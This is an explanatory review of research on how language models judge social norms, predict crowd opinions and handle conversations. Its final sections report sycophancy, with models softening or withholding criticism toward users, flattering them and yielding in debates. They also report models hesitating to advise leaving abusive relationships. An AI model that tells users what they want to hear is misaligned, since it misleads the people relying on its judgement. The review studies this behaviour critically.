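The study's control condition, a dictator game, makes this doubtful. Ben can't return anything in that game, so whatever Ann sends is a gift. People sent $3.60, which leaves about $2.40 of the $6 they sent in the trust game that depended on the hope of a return. For GPT-4, which sent $6.30 in the dictator game, the difference was only $0.60. GPT-4 sent about as much as people did in the trust game, but largely for a different reason, since most of that amount reflected generosity rather than trust.

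In another comparison, by contrast, GPT-4 exaggerated the human preference for relying on people over luck. Players chose between a fixed sum and a risk with a 46% chance of success, which depended on either a gamble or another person's good will. Among people, 54% took the risk when it depended on another person and 29% when it was a gamble. For GPT-4, the figures were 72% and 21%.

Neither difference is plainly a mistake. Giving away $6.30 is generous, and the rules of the game allow it. But a model, unlike a person playing for real money, risks nothing, so its choices reflect its prediction of what an invented person would do, or what sounds admirable, rather than a willingness to be vulnerable.

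### What GPT-4.1 expects people to return

Ben's side of the game can be studied as a prediction. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested what 20 models expect a receiver to return. To get the full range of a model's expectations (its prior) rather than one estimate, they used a chain of predictions.

The chain starts with an arbitrary share, say 0.9. A program simulates five pairs of players in which the senders give $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, and the receivers return each of the tripled dollars with a probability of 0.9. The model takes these five results as input and predicts the share that the next receiver will return. If it predicts 0.8, the program simulates five new pairs with 0.8, and so on for 30 rounds. If the model's prior expectation is lower than the share in the results, each prediction moves slightly towards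 that expectation. Eventually the predictions no longer depend on the starting share.

How quickly this happens depends on the strength of the expectation. Human returns have a mean of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114. For an ideal reasoner with expectations to match, these count for as much as 17 observed dollars, while the five new results contain 75. Its next prediction would be

(17 × 0.372 + 75 × share just observed) / 92

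Each round therefore leaves about 82% of the previous round's distance from the expected share, so less than 2% of the original distance remains after 20 rounds. This fits Yan and colleagues' observation that the models' chains typically settled within 20 rounds.

GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns than people give. Predictions from some models, such as Qwen2.5-72B, had two separate peaks, as if receivers were either generous or stingy.

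The method estimates the average of a model's expectations more reliably than their spread. It recovers their full distribution only if each prediction is a random draw from it. If the model always gives its best estimate instead, the predictions cluster too tightly. For the ideal reasoner above, the standard deviation would be about 0.08 instead of 0.114. The ranking of models depends on the full distribution, so it could partly reflect how the models answer rather than their expectations.

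GPT-4.1 may also have encountered the human figures in training, since they come from a meta-analysis published in 2011, and the prompt told the models to imagine being a behavioural economics researcher. Using a published average is a legitimate way to predict what strangers do, but it is different from judging a particular stranger well.

The question was about what other people would return, so a forecast that is too low is an error. The low forecasts from GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast are therefore among the few results on trust in which a model is measurably wrong about people in general. If the question had been about how much the model itself would return, a low answer would have been ungenerous but not factually wrong. The two questions are related, since GPT-4.1's predictions about others helped to predict its own returns when it played the receiver, but only marginally better than the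 human distribution did (correlations of 0.823 and 0.817).

Yan and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 in place of people and varied the description of the sender. If a sender gave $6, the model's predictions implied a return of about $3.30 to someone cold and incompetent, $3.60 if they were cold but competent, $6.20 if warm but incompetent, and $8.10 if both warm and competent. Warmth raised the predicted return far more than competence did, in line with research on how people judge one another. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate the warmth and competence of public figures and occupations. Those ratings explained 81% of the variation in the returns it predicted for them. Because both sets of numbers came from GPT-4.1, this result shows that the model is consistent, but not that people would agree with it.

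The descriptions applied to the sender, who has already taken the risk. When GPT-4.1 predicts a larger return for the education campaigner Malala Yousafzai than for Mark Zuckerberg, it is predicting how well a stranger would treat each of them. Yan and colleagues suggest that people may trust Yousafzai more. This is quite likely true, but to test it they would have to make her the receiver and measure how much money others were willing to send her.

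## Disagreement within the crowd

Suppose half of a crowd finds a joke harmless and rates its offensiveness at 1, while the other half finds it appalling and rates it at 9. The average is 5, so a model that outputs 5 has no error against the consensus, even though its rating is four points away from that of every person in the crowd.

Mean absolute error can't distinguish a model that matches half of a divided crowd from one that matches nobody, even when the model is compared with individuals. If half the crowd answers 1 and the other half answers 9, an answer of 1 is right for one half and eight points off for the other, so its average error is four points. Every answer between 1 and 9 has the same average error.

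### Scoring against all the answers

A better method is to use a soft label, which records the share of people who gave each answer (here, 50% for 1 and 50% for 9) instead of a single number. Researchers then need shares from the model too. They get them by asking it the same question many times, using the probabilities it assigns to each answer, or asking it what percentage of people would give each answer.

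The earth mover's distance compares the two sets of shares. It is the average number of points by which the model's answers would have to move to match the crowd's. If Hₖ is the share of the crowd that answered k or lower, and Mₖ is the same share for the model, then on a scale from 1 to 9

distance = |H₁ − M₁| + |H₂ − M₂| + … + |H₈ − M₈|

For the joke, Hₖ is 0.5 at every step from 1 to 8. For a model that always answers 5, Mₖ is 0 up to 4 and 1 from 5 onwards, so all eight differences are 0.5 and the distance is 4. The table also gives a simpler measure, total variation, which is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the crowd's, regardless of how far.

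| Model's answers to the joke | Error against the average | Earth mover's distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| Always 1 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Each number from 1 to 9 equally often | 0 | 1.8 | 78% |
| 1 in 70% of answers, 9 in 30% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 1 in half of answers, 9 in half | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Both measures give a poor score to the model that always answers 5, but they rank the model that always answers 1 differently. Total variation ranks it higher because half the crowd also answered 1.

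Neither measure distinguishes real disagreement from carelessness. If the ratings are spread out because people clicked at random, a model gets a good score for imitating random clicks. Asking the same people again a week later would help, since people with real opinions mostly repeat them.

### Dilemmas that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) scored ten models this way on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma has about 32 verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" from commenters, and the researchers collected the same number from each model. Because there are only two possible verdicts, both measures reduce to the difference between the commenters' and the model's shares of "acceptable" verdicts. If 60% of the commenters' verdicts and 90% of the model's are "acceptable", the difference is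 0.3.

The average difference between models and people was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. A panel that drew its answers from all the models did best, at 0.22. The models came close to people on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the difference rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel, often because the models kept answering "acceptable".

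The results show that the models fail to convey how divided people are. With 32 verdicts from people and 32 from the model, chance alone would put a perfect predictor off by about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma, far less than the 0.34 observed. But the rise in error doesn't show that models understand divisive dilemmas less well. A model that always gives the majority verdict is off by 0.05 when 95% of people agree and by 0.45 when 55% do, even if it understands both dilemmas equally well. A coin toss would score almost perfectly on the most divided dilemmas.

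The models' reasons were also less varied. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 types. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's, and autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Some of this difference is expected, because the human explanations came from many writers and the others from a few models. Giving the models invented ages and genders did not help, but giving them values sampled from people's explanations of similar dilemmas improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3%.

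### Common sense in people and simulated crowds

In their study of common sense, Nguyen and colleagues scored individuals and whole populations separately. An individual's score combines how often she agrees with the majority (consensus) and how often she correctly predicts what the majority thinks (awareness):

individual score = √(consensus × awareness)

Each person rated 50 of the 4,407 statements, and the researchers compared each person with each model on those 50. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, and 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third of people.

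Models did much worse here than on everyday norms, where GPT-4.5 beat every participant. Most of the models here are older, but the scoring also differs. Half of the score depends on the model's own opinion, and because the answers are yes or no, models can't benefit from predicting an average to two decimals. Some majorities are also very narrow. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up", and a different group of 21 might well have rejected it.

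For the second analysis, which treats a model's probability of "yes" as the share of a simulated population, the researchers scored each statement by how close the population was to unanimity and how many of its members predicted the majority view. If d is the share that agrees and a is the share that predicts the majority correctly,

statement score = √(2 × |d − 0.5| × a)

Among people, 86% agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country" and 95% expected others to agree, for a score of 0.83. In GPT-3.5's simulated population, 95% agreed but only 40% expected others to, for a score of 0.60.

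Across all statements, the best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, while two random halves of the human crowd correlated at 0.60. With the same Spearman–Brown correction as before, a perfect predictor would correlate with the human scores at about 0.87.

Newer models did not always do better, with GPT-4o reaching only 0.13 while GPT-3.5 reached 0.33. Many models gave nearly every statement a probability close to 0 or 1, so their simulated populations were almost unanimous. The researchers suspect that this comes from instruction tuning and training on human preferences, which reward a single good answer. Such training is useful for an assistant but makes the model a poor substitute for a crowd.

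### Four hundred rules of thumb

Another approach is to calculate a separate consensus for each group of people. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) did this with 11 models and 400 rules of thumb, such as "It's rude to mislead people about your health." Fifty people from a pool of 100 Americans had judged each rule. Both they and the models estimated what share of people would agree with the rule, choosing from five options, from under 1% to over 90%.

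The researchers numbered the options from 0 to 4 and measured

distance = |crowd's most common option − model's option|

A refusal counted as 4. The measure reflects how far off an answer is but not how divided the crowd was, as the researchers acknowledge. If two options tie, it uses their average, so the result for the joke would again be 5, which nobody chose.

In some cases, the format of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-3.5's answers were on average 1.78 options away from the crowd's with a plain list of options, and 0.60 away when a table explained them. The small Llama 3.1 model's distance rose from 0.79 with the plain list to 2.46 when each option came with a description. With the table, the closest models to the crowd were Snowflake's Arctic (0.51) and the largest Llama 3.1 (0.55).

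Galarnyk and colleagues then found the group closest to each model. Six models were closest to women and five to men. Nine were closest to people aged 18 to 29 and the other two to people in their thirties. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and three to those earning under $30,000. The researchers conclude that models align with younger, wealthier adults and may leave others unrepresented.

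The evidence on income is weak. Only 15 of the 100 raters were in the $75,000 to $100,000 band, so about seven or eight of them judged each rule, and their most common answer could easily change with one more rater. All eight models were compared with the same 15 people, so the models' results are not independent evidence. The raters were also estimating how many people would agree, so the comparison shows whose guesses about public opinion the models share, not whose values.

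The study also reports that people agreed with one another less than the models did. People scored −0.032 and models scored between 0.109 and 0.155, where 0 is again the level expected by chance. The figure for people is doubtful, because this measure cannot fall below about −0.02 with 50 raters per rule. If human agreement really was close to zero, the crowd's answers hardly varied from rule to rule, and a model could have scored well by giving the same answer every time.

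### Forty-eight countries

Researchers can also divide a crowd by nationality. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral values in 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes the method. Respondents used a 1-to-5 scale to rate statements about care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o estimated how the average person in each country would answer, ten times per question. The researchers ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro.

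To measure the overall error for a country, they combined the errors on the six values:

distance = √[ Σ (model's estimate − survey average)² ]

A model that is half a point off on every value has a distance of about 1.2. The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. According to *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, an earlier summary of the same research, the GPT models overestimated care and underestimated purity. The models also tended to overestimate overall moral concern in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

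Dolan reports that the pattern persisted when 4,666 people in nine countries answered in their own languages and the models received prompts in those languages, so the language of the survey doesn't explain it. Differences in how people use rating scales could explain some of it. If people in one country tend to agree with survey statements, a model that doesn't account for this tendency will seem to underestimate their morality. But this tendency would affect all six values in much the same way, and the errors differed between values.

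The samples came from the internet, so they may overrepresent educated people with international contacts. The comparison also concerns national averages, so a model could estimate Nigeria's average perfectly and still fail to predict how Nigerians differ from one another.

### Finding the consensus, if there is one

Dividing people by income or nationality assumes that these are the divisions that matter. Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in 1986, starts from people's answers instead. It was meant for anthropologists who want to know what a community believes but have no answer key. Its main assumption is that people who know their culture well tend to agree with one another, so researchers can infer both the shared answers and how well each person knows them from the pattern of agreement.

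In a simple version, the correlation between two people's answers equals the product of their "competence" scores. Suppose Ada and Bo correlate at 0.72, Ada and Cy at 0.54, and Bo and Cy at 0.48. Then

Ada's competence = √(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9

By the same method, Bo's competence is 0.8 and Cy's is 0.6. The estimated consensus is an average of everyone's answers, giving more weight to people with higher competence. Researchers also check how much of the agreement a single shared pattern explains. If it explains little, the crowd may have no consensus to estimate.

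In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to the World Values Survey in ten countries. They had ten models answer as people from each country, with six prompts each, and compared the models' consensus with the human one. The two matched on 80% to 100% of questions about religious values, but on only 36% to 48% of those about science and technology. On both topics, the models agreed with one another more than people did. On happiness, in countries with little ethnic diversity, the models matched the human consensus on 36% of questions and agreed with one another less than people did.

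Some of the extra agreement comes from the design. The sixty sets of answers come from only ten models, five of them from the Qwen family, and one model tends to repeat itself across prompts, so the answers are less independent than those of sixty people. Pothugunta and Lalor also warn that a high competence score means closeness to the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge.

Pothugunta and Lalor's version of the theory has a further problem with divided crowds. Suppose people rate many jokes, and half of them are appalled by exactly the jokes that the other half finds harmless. A single pattern then explains all the agreement, with positive scores for one camp and negative scores for the other. Negative scores are normally a sign that there is no single consensus, but their formula drops the minus signs. Everybody would count as fully competent, and the consensus on every joke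 would be 5. Real camps are seldom so completely opposed, but opinion on religion or migration may come close.

Later versions of the theory allow for several incompatible consensuses. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes one that looks for groups of raters who agree and estimates a consensus for each group. The researchers tested it on humour and first impressions, among other subjects. For the joke, such a method could report two answers, 1 and 9, without anyone choosing the groups in advance.

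### When a soft label hides disagreement

Some soft labels have a different meaning from the shares described above. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested whether Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick could recognise appeals to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in tweets, Reddit comments and news. Their labels give the probability that a text really contains such an appeal, based on the annotators' answers and estimated reliability:

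probability of an answer ∝ how common it is × the chance that each annotator would respond as she did if it were true

Suppose that one text in five appeals to care, and that annotators miss half of these appeals and report one in 10% of the other texts. If one of three annotators reports an appeal, the probability that the text contains one is 28%. If two do, it is 78%. If 50 of 100 do, it is almost 100%, because so many false alarms would be very unlikely. This calculation assumes that every text has one true answer and treats disagreement as error. That is reasonable if half the annotators overlooked something, but wrong if they understood the text and disagreed about it.

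By this standard, the models typically ranked among the top 25% of annotators. They missed 19.4% of the appeals on average, compared with 52.7% for people, but had slightly more false alarms (16.1% compared with 10.1%). People seem to miss a lot. For example, no annotator found moral language in a comment that called somebody's behaviour "immoral and extremely disrespectful". Claude found all five kinds of appeal in the same comment, which was arguably too generous.

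The size of the models' lead is less certain, because Skorski and Landowska included each model as an extra annotator when they estimated the true answers. The news extracts had only about 1.3 human annotations each, so each model's own answer strongly influenced the standard used to judge it. People's answers also counted towards the standard used to judge them, but no person labelled every extract. For the Reddit comments, the ranking compares each model with just six people.

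### Is consensus the right standard?

The best argument for using consensus is that it shows what people expect, which is often what somebody needs to know. A person preparing for a job interview abroad wants to know what will put the interviewers off, whether or not they are right to mind. Nguyen and colleagues go further and define common sense as whatever the members of a community believe together, so there is no separate truth for the majority to get wrong. Using a crowd also limits the influence of researchers' own opinions. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers in tests of common sense.

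However, a consensus can be prejudiced. In 1958, most Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people, and a model that matched their ratings of such a couple holding hands in public would have had a perfect score. Those answers would have been correct as predictions of the ratings, and might have usefully warned the couple, but a model that gave them as its own view would have shared the prejudice. Similarly, religious bias in a model's lending decisions would not be justified just because people have the same bias.

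A consensus score can also hide the judgements of a minority. If 90% of people rate a remark's offensiveness at 2 and 10% rate it at 8, the average is 2.6 and the most common answer is 2. The 10% may be the people the remark is about, who are best placed to know whether it hurts. Models agree slightly less with Black annotators than with White ones about offensive posts, and scoring the models against the whole crowd can conceal this difference. A separate consensus for each group would reveal it, but someone would still have to decide whose judgement should count for which remark.

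Some questions have no single answer for a model to match. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore uses the majority verdict on moral scenarios only as a practical point of comparison, and also compares the reasons that people and models choose.

Matching the whole distribution isn't always right either. If half the crowd finds a joke harmless and half finds it appalling, a model that gives each answer to half its users would score perfectly, but the answer each user got would depend on luck. That suits a simulation of a crowd. Someone deciding whether to tell the joke at a wedding needs to know that about half the guests will probably hate it. Researchers can test for that kind of answer by asking models for percentages, as Amin and colleagues did with toxic comments.

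## From judging situations to handling them

In most of the tests described so far, a model judges a situation from the outside. In ordinary use, it takes part in a conversation, and what it says may differ from what it would have judged best.

### Picking the best response

A situational judgement test describes a problem, usually at work, and asks the candidate to pick the best and worst of several responses. Employers have used such tests for decades. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) tested five chatbots of that year on teamwork. The test has 12 scenarios with four responses each, and its developers based the answer key on ratings by 109 experts. A correct choice earns a point, and mistaking the worst response for the best, or the reverse, loses one. Scores run from −24 to 24, and guessing gives about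 0. The key was not public, so the chatbots could not have memorised it.

The comparison group was 276 pilot applicants, who took the test as part of their application. Such applicants tend to do better on these tests than the general population. Each chatbot took the test ten times.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 |
| you.com | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT | 14.5 |
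| Pilot applicants | 14.2 |
| Google Gemini | 13.9 |

The applicants' scores had a standard deviation of 3.27, so if they follow a bell curve, Claude did better than about 94% of applicants. The scores of ChatGPT and Gemini did not differ significantly from the applicants'. In one scenario, 59% of the applicants found the best response, but none of the chatbots did in any of their 50 attempts.

Choosing from a list leaves out much of what makes social situations hard. In a test item, Mara might have been quiet since Tom made a joke, and the four possible responses might include a private apology and another joke. Most people would choose the apology. In real life, Tom would have to notice that Mara is quiet, connect this with his joke, think of apologising and find words that don't make things worse. He would then have to deal with her answer, and she may not know what he is talking about.

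Employers can accept these omissions because people's scores predict how well they do their jobs and work in teams, but nobody has shown that this holds for chatbots. In an interview with Dolan (2024, *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*), Mittelstädt acknowledges that a good score does not guarantee competent responses in real and more complex situations.

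### Playing a character to the end of the story

*SOCIALEVAL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing conduct by having models play the main character in 153 branching stories. In one, three bullies corner a schoolboy called Ming Qin and demand his money. If he hands it over and begs them to let him go, he escapes and can look for help. If he threatens to call a teacher, they beat him and take the money. Whether the bullying stops depends on later choices.

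Each model receives two scores. The first is the share of stories in which its character reaches his goal. The second measures interpersonal ability, using 2,493 multiple-choice questions about the same stories. In each question, the model has to pick the line that properly uses a particular skill, such as persuasion.

| | Reached the goal (Chinese / English) | Interpersonal ability (Chinese / English) |
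|---|---|---|
| Average person | 62% / 55% | 80% / 79% |
| Best of 19 models | 47% / 46% | 78% / 75% |

A story has about nine endings on average, of which 1.4 count as successes, so random choices would reach the goal roughly 15% of the time. The models did much better than that, but they were further behind people at reaching goals than at recognising skills.

Some of this difference arises because errors accumulate. With about two options at each point, a story with nine endings takes roughly three choices. A player who chooses well 85% of the time makes three good choices in a row 61% of the time. At 78%, the figure falls to 47%. A seven-point difference per choice would therefore be enough to produce the gap in the Chinese stories. But the gap in interpersonal ability is under three points, so accumulation is probably not the whole explanation.

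The human baseline rests on little data, since it comes from 20 graduate students who each played only 14 stories. The published "best human" score of 100% for every type of story mostly shows that, for each type, at least one student got a couple of stories right.

Models did worst in stories where the goal required acting against other people's interests. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 reached the goal in 54% of prosocial stories and 28% of antisocial ones, compared with 65% and 51% for people. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues looked at stories where people succeeded and a model failed, and labelled the lines each had chosen as positive, neutral or negative. People chose a positive line 38% of the time, GPT-4o 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 65%. The researchers conclude that models prefer kind behaviour even when it defeats the goal.

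This explanation fits the weaker models better than the strong ones. DeepSeek-R1 chose positive lines 39% of the time, almost exactly as often as people, but still reached far fewer goals, so excessive kindness can't explain much of its failure. It is also debatable whether a model that fails to manipulate someone has shown poor social skills.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices reflect what they would say without options to choose from. They had five models write the next line themselves and asked annotators whether it resembled any of the options. It did in 67% of cases in Chinese and 60% in English, and in those cases the models chose the matching option about 80% of the time. The researchers take this as support for multiple choice. But the chosen option matched the model's own line in only about half of all cases, because a third or more of the lines resembled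 none of the options.

### What to say about a bad cake

Being kind often conflicts with being honest. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured how models balance the two, using short scenarios from an earlier study of people. In one, someone who has baked a cake asks a knowledgeable friend how it tasted. The scenario gives the friend's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers tested models as an observer predicting the friend's remark, as the friend, and as an assistant.

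They then fitted a formula that psychologists had developed to explain human politeness:

value of a remark = a × honesty + b × kindness + c × impression

Honesty is the logarithm of the probability that the baker will infer the true number of stars. Kindness is the average number of stars she will infer. Impression is how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be known for. The higher a remark's value, the more likely the speaker is to choose it.

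The next table applies the formula to a one-star cake, with invented numbers and without the impression term. The weights a and b add up to 1.

| Remark | Chance that she infers one star | Stars she infers on average | Value if a = 0.7 | Value if a = 0.4 | Value if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | **0.20** | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | 20% | 2.5 | −0.38 | **0.86** | 1.68 |
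| "Good" | 1% | 4.0 | −2.02 | 0.56 | **2.28** |

A speaker who cares mostly about honesty says "terrible", one who cares mostly about kindness says "good", and one in between says "not amazing". People in the earlier study also used such indirect remarks when told to be both informative and kind.

Murthy and colleagues also estimated the balance that speakers wanted to project, on a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty). For people, it was 0.49 when they were trying to be informative, 0.37 when they were trying to be kind and 0.36 when they were trying to be both. Models given the same goals moved much further in each direction. When told to make someone feel good, they gave a lot of weight to appearing kind but little to being honest or even to being kind. Murthy and colleagues see this as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Without a stated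 goal, models that reasoned before answering scored about 0.2 higher, closer to honesty, than models that did not. The human study had no such condition, so it is unclear whether people are more or less honest than models by default.

Comparing the three framings could have shown whether a model says the same thing to the baker that it expects a friend to say. But the main results average over all three, which hides any difference between judging and acting.

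### Advice in the model's own words

To do away with lists of options, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026), in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, used 3,023 dilemmas that listeners had sent to a Danish radio programme, where a panel of usually three guests discusses what to do. In one, a woman keeps finding out, and only by asking, that her partner Finn has been seeing his ex-girlfriend. Models received each dilemma with a request for advice and answered freely. One language model then listed the actions that the answer advised or discouraged, and another compared the list with the guests' advice. The final score is the average of two measures:

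stated agreement = actions on which both agree / (model's actions + panel's actions)

explicit agreement = actions on which both agree / (actions on which both agree + actions on which they conflict)

A small model, Mistral Small 3.2, scored highest at 0.568. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored about 0.52, and the Danish model Odin Large scored lowest at 0.484.

These scores understate how well the models agree with the panel, because the formula as printed gives two identical lists of actions only 0.5 for stated agreement, so perfect agreement would average 0.75. The formula also favours short answers. The panel mentions about eight actions per dilemma. A model that agrees with the panel on five of them gets 5/16, or 0.31, for stated agreement if it lists eight actions itself, but 5/28, or 0.18, if it lists twenty. Mistral Small's answers were shorter and vaguer than those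 of the larger Mistral model, so its lead may have little to do with knowledge of Danish norms. The ranking also lacks a human baseline. Scoring each guest against the other two would have supplied one.

Kostiuk and colleagues did not put the same dilemmas to models as multiple-choice questions, so their results can't show how much the format matters. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) reports that a model scored 94.0% for accuracy on multiple-choice questions about social norms and 17.2% for faithfulness to reference norms in open-ended answers, but the questions and scoring both differed. Training on open-ended answers raised faithfulness to 34.9% and lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 83.5%, mainly because the model stopped answering in the required format. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence because it kept the conflict the same and varied how models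 had to respond. The models' verdicts changed with the format, and in many cases so did whether they blamed the narrator. Open-ended results can therefore differ from multiple-choice results, though nobody has measured by how much for everyday norms.

### The verdict in private and to the user's face

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, compared how models judge a situation with how they respond to the person in it. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had seven models evaluate "the narrator's actions". They then sent the models the same posts as though the user had written them. In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. One model called this highly unethical when evaluating the narrator. When the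 user was the juror, the same model said that the experience must have been surprising and intense, though it did mention that jurors should be impartial.

When addressing the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its critical verdicts, GPT-5 withheld 40.6% and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 rarely added criticism when addressing the user (4% of the time or less), so random inconsistency does not explain their withheld verdicts.

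The instructions explain some of it, however. The evaluation prompt included a request for a judgement, while the user's message contained only the post, and a reply that avoided the question counted as not blaming the user. Some models may not have given a verdict because they weren't asked for one. People are also more tactful to someone's face, and without a human comparison it is hard to say how much softening is too much.

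A second experiment avoids the problem of instructions by changing only the description of the user's mood. Telling the models that the user had been lonely raised the share of withheld verdicts by 12.9 percentage points on average, and mentioning distress raised it by 10.3. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat such feelings as a sign of vulnerability and hold back criticism. But mentioning joy raised the share by 7.8 points, so more than half of the effect may come from mentioning any emotion.

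### Do better judges behave better?

Models that judge social situations well also tend to handle them well. In Zhou and colleagues' published results, the 19 models' scores for interpersonal ability and for reaching goals correlate at 0.95 in Chinese. But both scores come from choosing between written lines, and both rise with model size, so general ability could account for much of the correlation. The correlation is also a poor guide to individual cases. In *APRil*, for example, a model could analyse a message perfectly and then write a reply that scored zero.

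A stronger test is to improve a model's judgement and see whether its behaviour improves too. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used prompts and further training to raise the scores of GPT-4o and a small Llama 3.1 model on standard theory of mind tests. When the models then helped simulated users with school subjects, coding and editing, none of the methods significantly improved their help. This is not very surprising, since helping someone with a physics problem mainly requires knowing physics.

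Conversations about mental health are a fairer test. In these, the methods significantly improved GPT-4o's replies, but two of them made Llama's significantly worse on ethics. One hundred people also chatted with different versions of the models and ranked their replies, but the improvements were often too small for them to notice. Better judgement scores thus brought a modest and unreliable benefit in the conversations where they should matter most. Both models were old by 2026, and stronger models may make better use of what they infer.

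### Why conduct falls short

A model may behave badly because it lacks the relevant knowledge. If it overestimates how readily onlookers confront an offender, as the models tested by Rai and colleagues did, it might advise an onlooker in the corridor to confront Tom. The advice would be bad because the estimate was wrong, even though the model applied it correctly.

In other cases, the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares this to correctly predicting that an opponent will play rock and then playing scissors. Researchers can detect unused knowledge by giving the model a hint that adds no information about the situation. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) showed eight models 38 group chats whose members follow an unstated norm, such as responding to bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy, and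 had each model write the next message. On average, the models followed the norm in 33% of the chats, and in 46% when told that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant.

The hint's effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 37% to 84% and Claude Fable 5 from 47% to 82%. The hint did not reveal the norm, so both must already have been able to infer it from the chat. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. These two models may have failed to infer the norm, or inferred it but not acted on it. Gemini's gain calls for some caution, because another version of Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers and the test set excluded chats in which an earlier Gemini model followed the norm by default.

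Default habits can also override a norm that the model could have observed. In *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), six models joined simulated group chats in which the other members reacted when a model broke a hidden norm. The models complied 99% of the time in informal groups, but only 64% of the time in groups that expected formal address. After a reaction from the group, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed its behaviour 84% of the time, compared with 58% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Across models, direct complaints worked better than mockery (80% against 61%), which suggests that some models did not understand what the mockery meant.

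Training may also have given the model other goals, such as pleasing the user or avoiding risk. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four inexpensive models with the top-voted advice on 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships. In many cases, the models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as people did. But on 153 posts, many about abuse or threats, where at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving, the models recommended leaving about half as often as people did. Van Nuenen suggests safety training, the mixture of views in training data and the general design of assistants as plausible causes.

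Uncertainty about the situation seems unlikely to explain the gap, because the gap was widest on posts where commenters agreed most. But part of that pattern is automatic, because a stricter agreement threshold selects posts where more people say "leave". The forum's voting also rewards decisive advice, and nobody there has heard the partner's side. A model may therefore be right to hesitate before advising a stranger to end a relationship based on a few paragraphs.

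Researchers can show that training is responsible only by changing it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports an experiment in which models trained to be warmer made 11 percentage points more errors than the original versions when users stated a false belief. The gap was slightly larger when users also expressed emotion. Training for other qualities can have a similar side effect. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), rewarding a model for the quality of its moral arguments made it more decisive and more likely to accept the user's framing, but no better at moral judgement.

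Murthy and colleagues followed two small models through training on human or synthetic preferences. The balance between honesty and kindness shifted most in the first quarter of this training. Training on a dataset that emphasised harmlessness put more weight on kindness than training on one that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions. But the starting model had a larger and more lasting effect than the dataset, so preference training is not the only source of the tendency to please.

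It can be hard to tell whether a model failed to use its knowledge or had a competing goal. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) found that having a model adopt a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in debates. The model could therefore have held its position, but this result doesn't show whether it gave way because it had failed to reason the matter through or because it had learned to do so in training. The paper also found that alignment training made sycophancy worse, which favours the explanation that giving way was learned.

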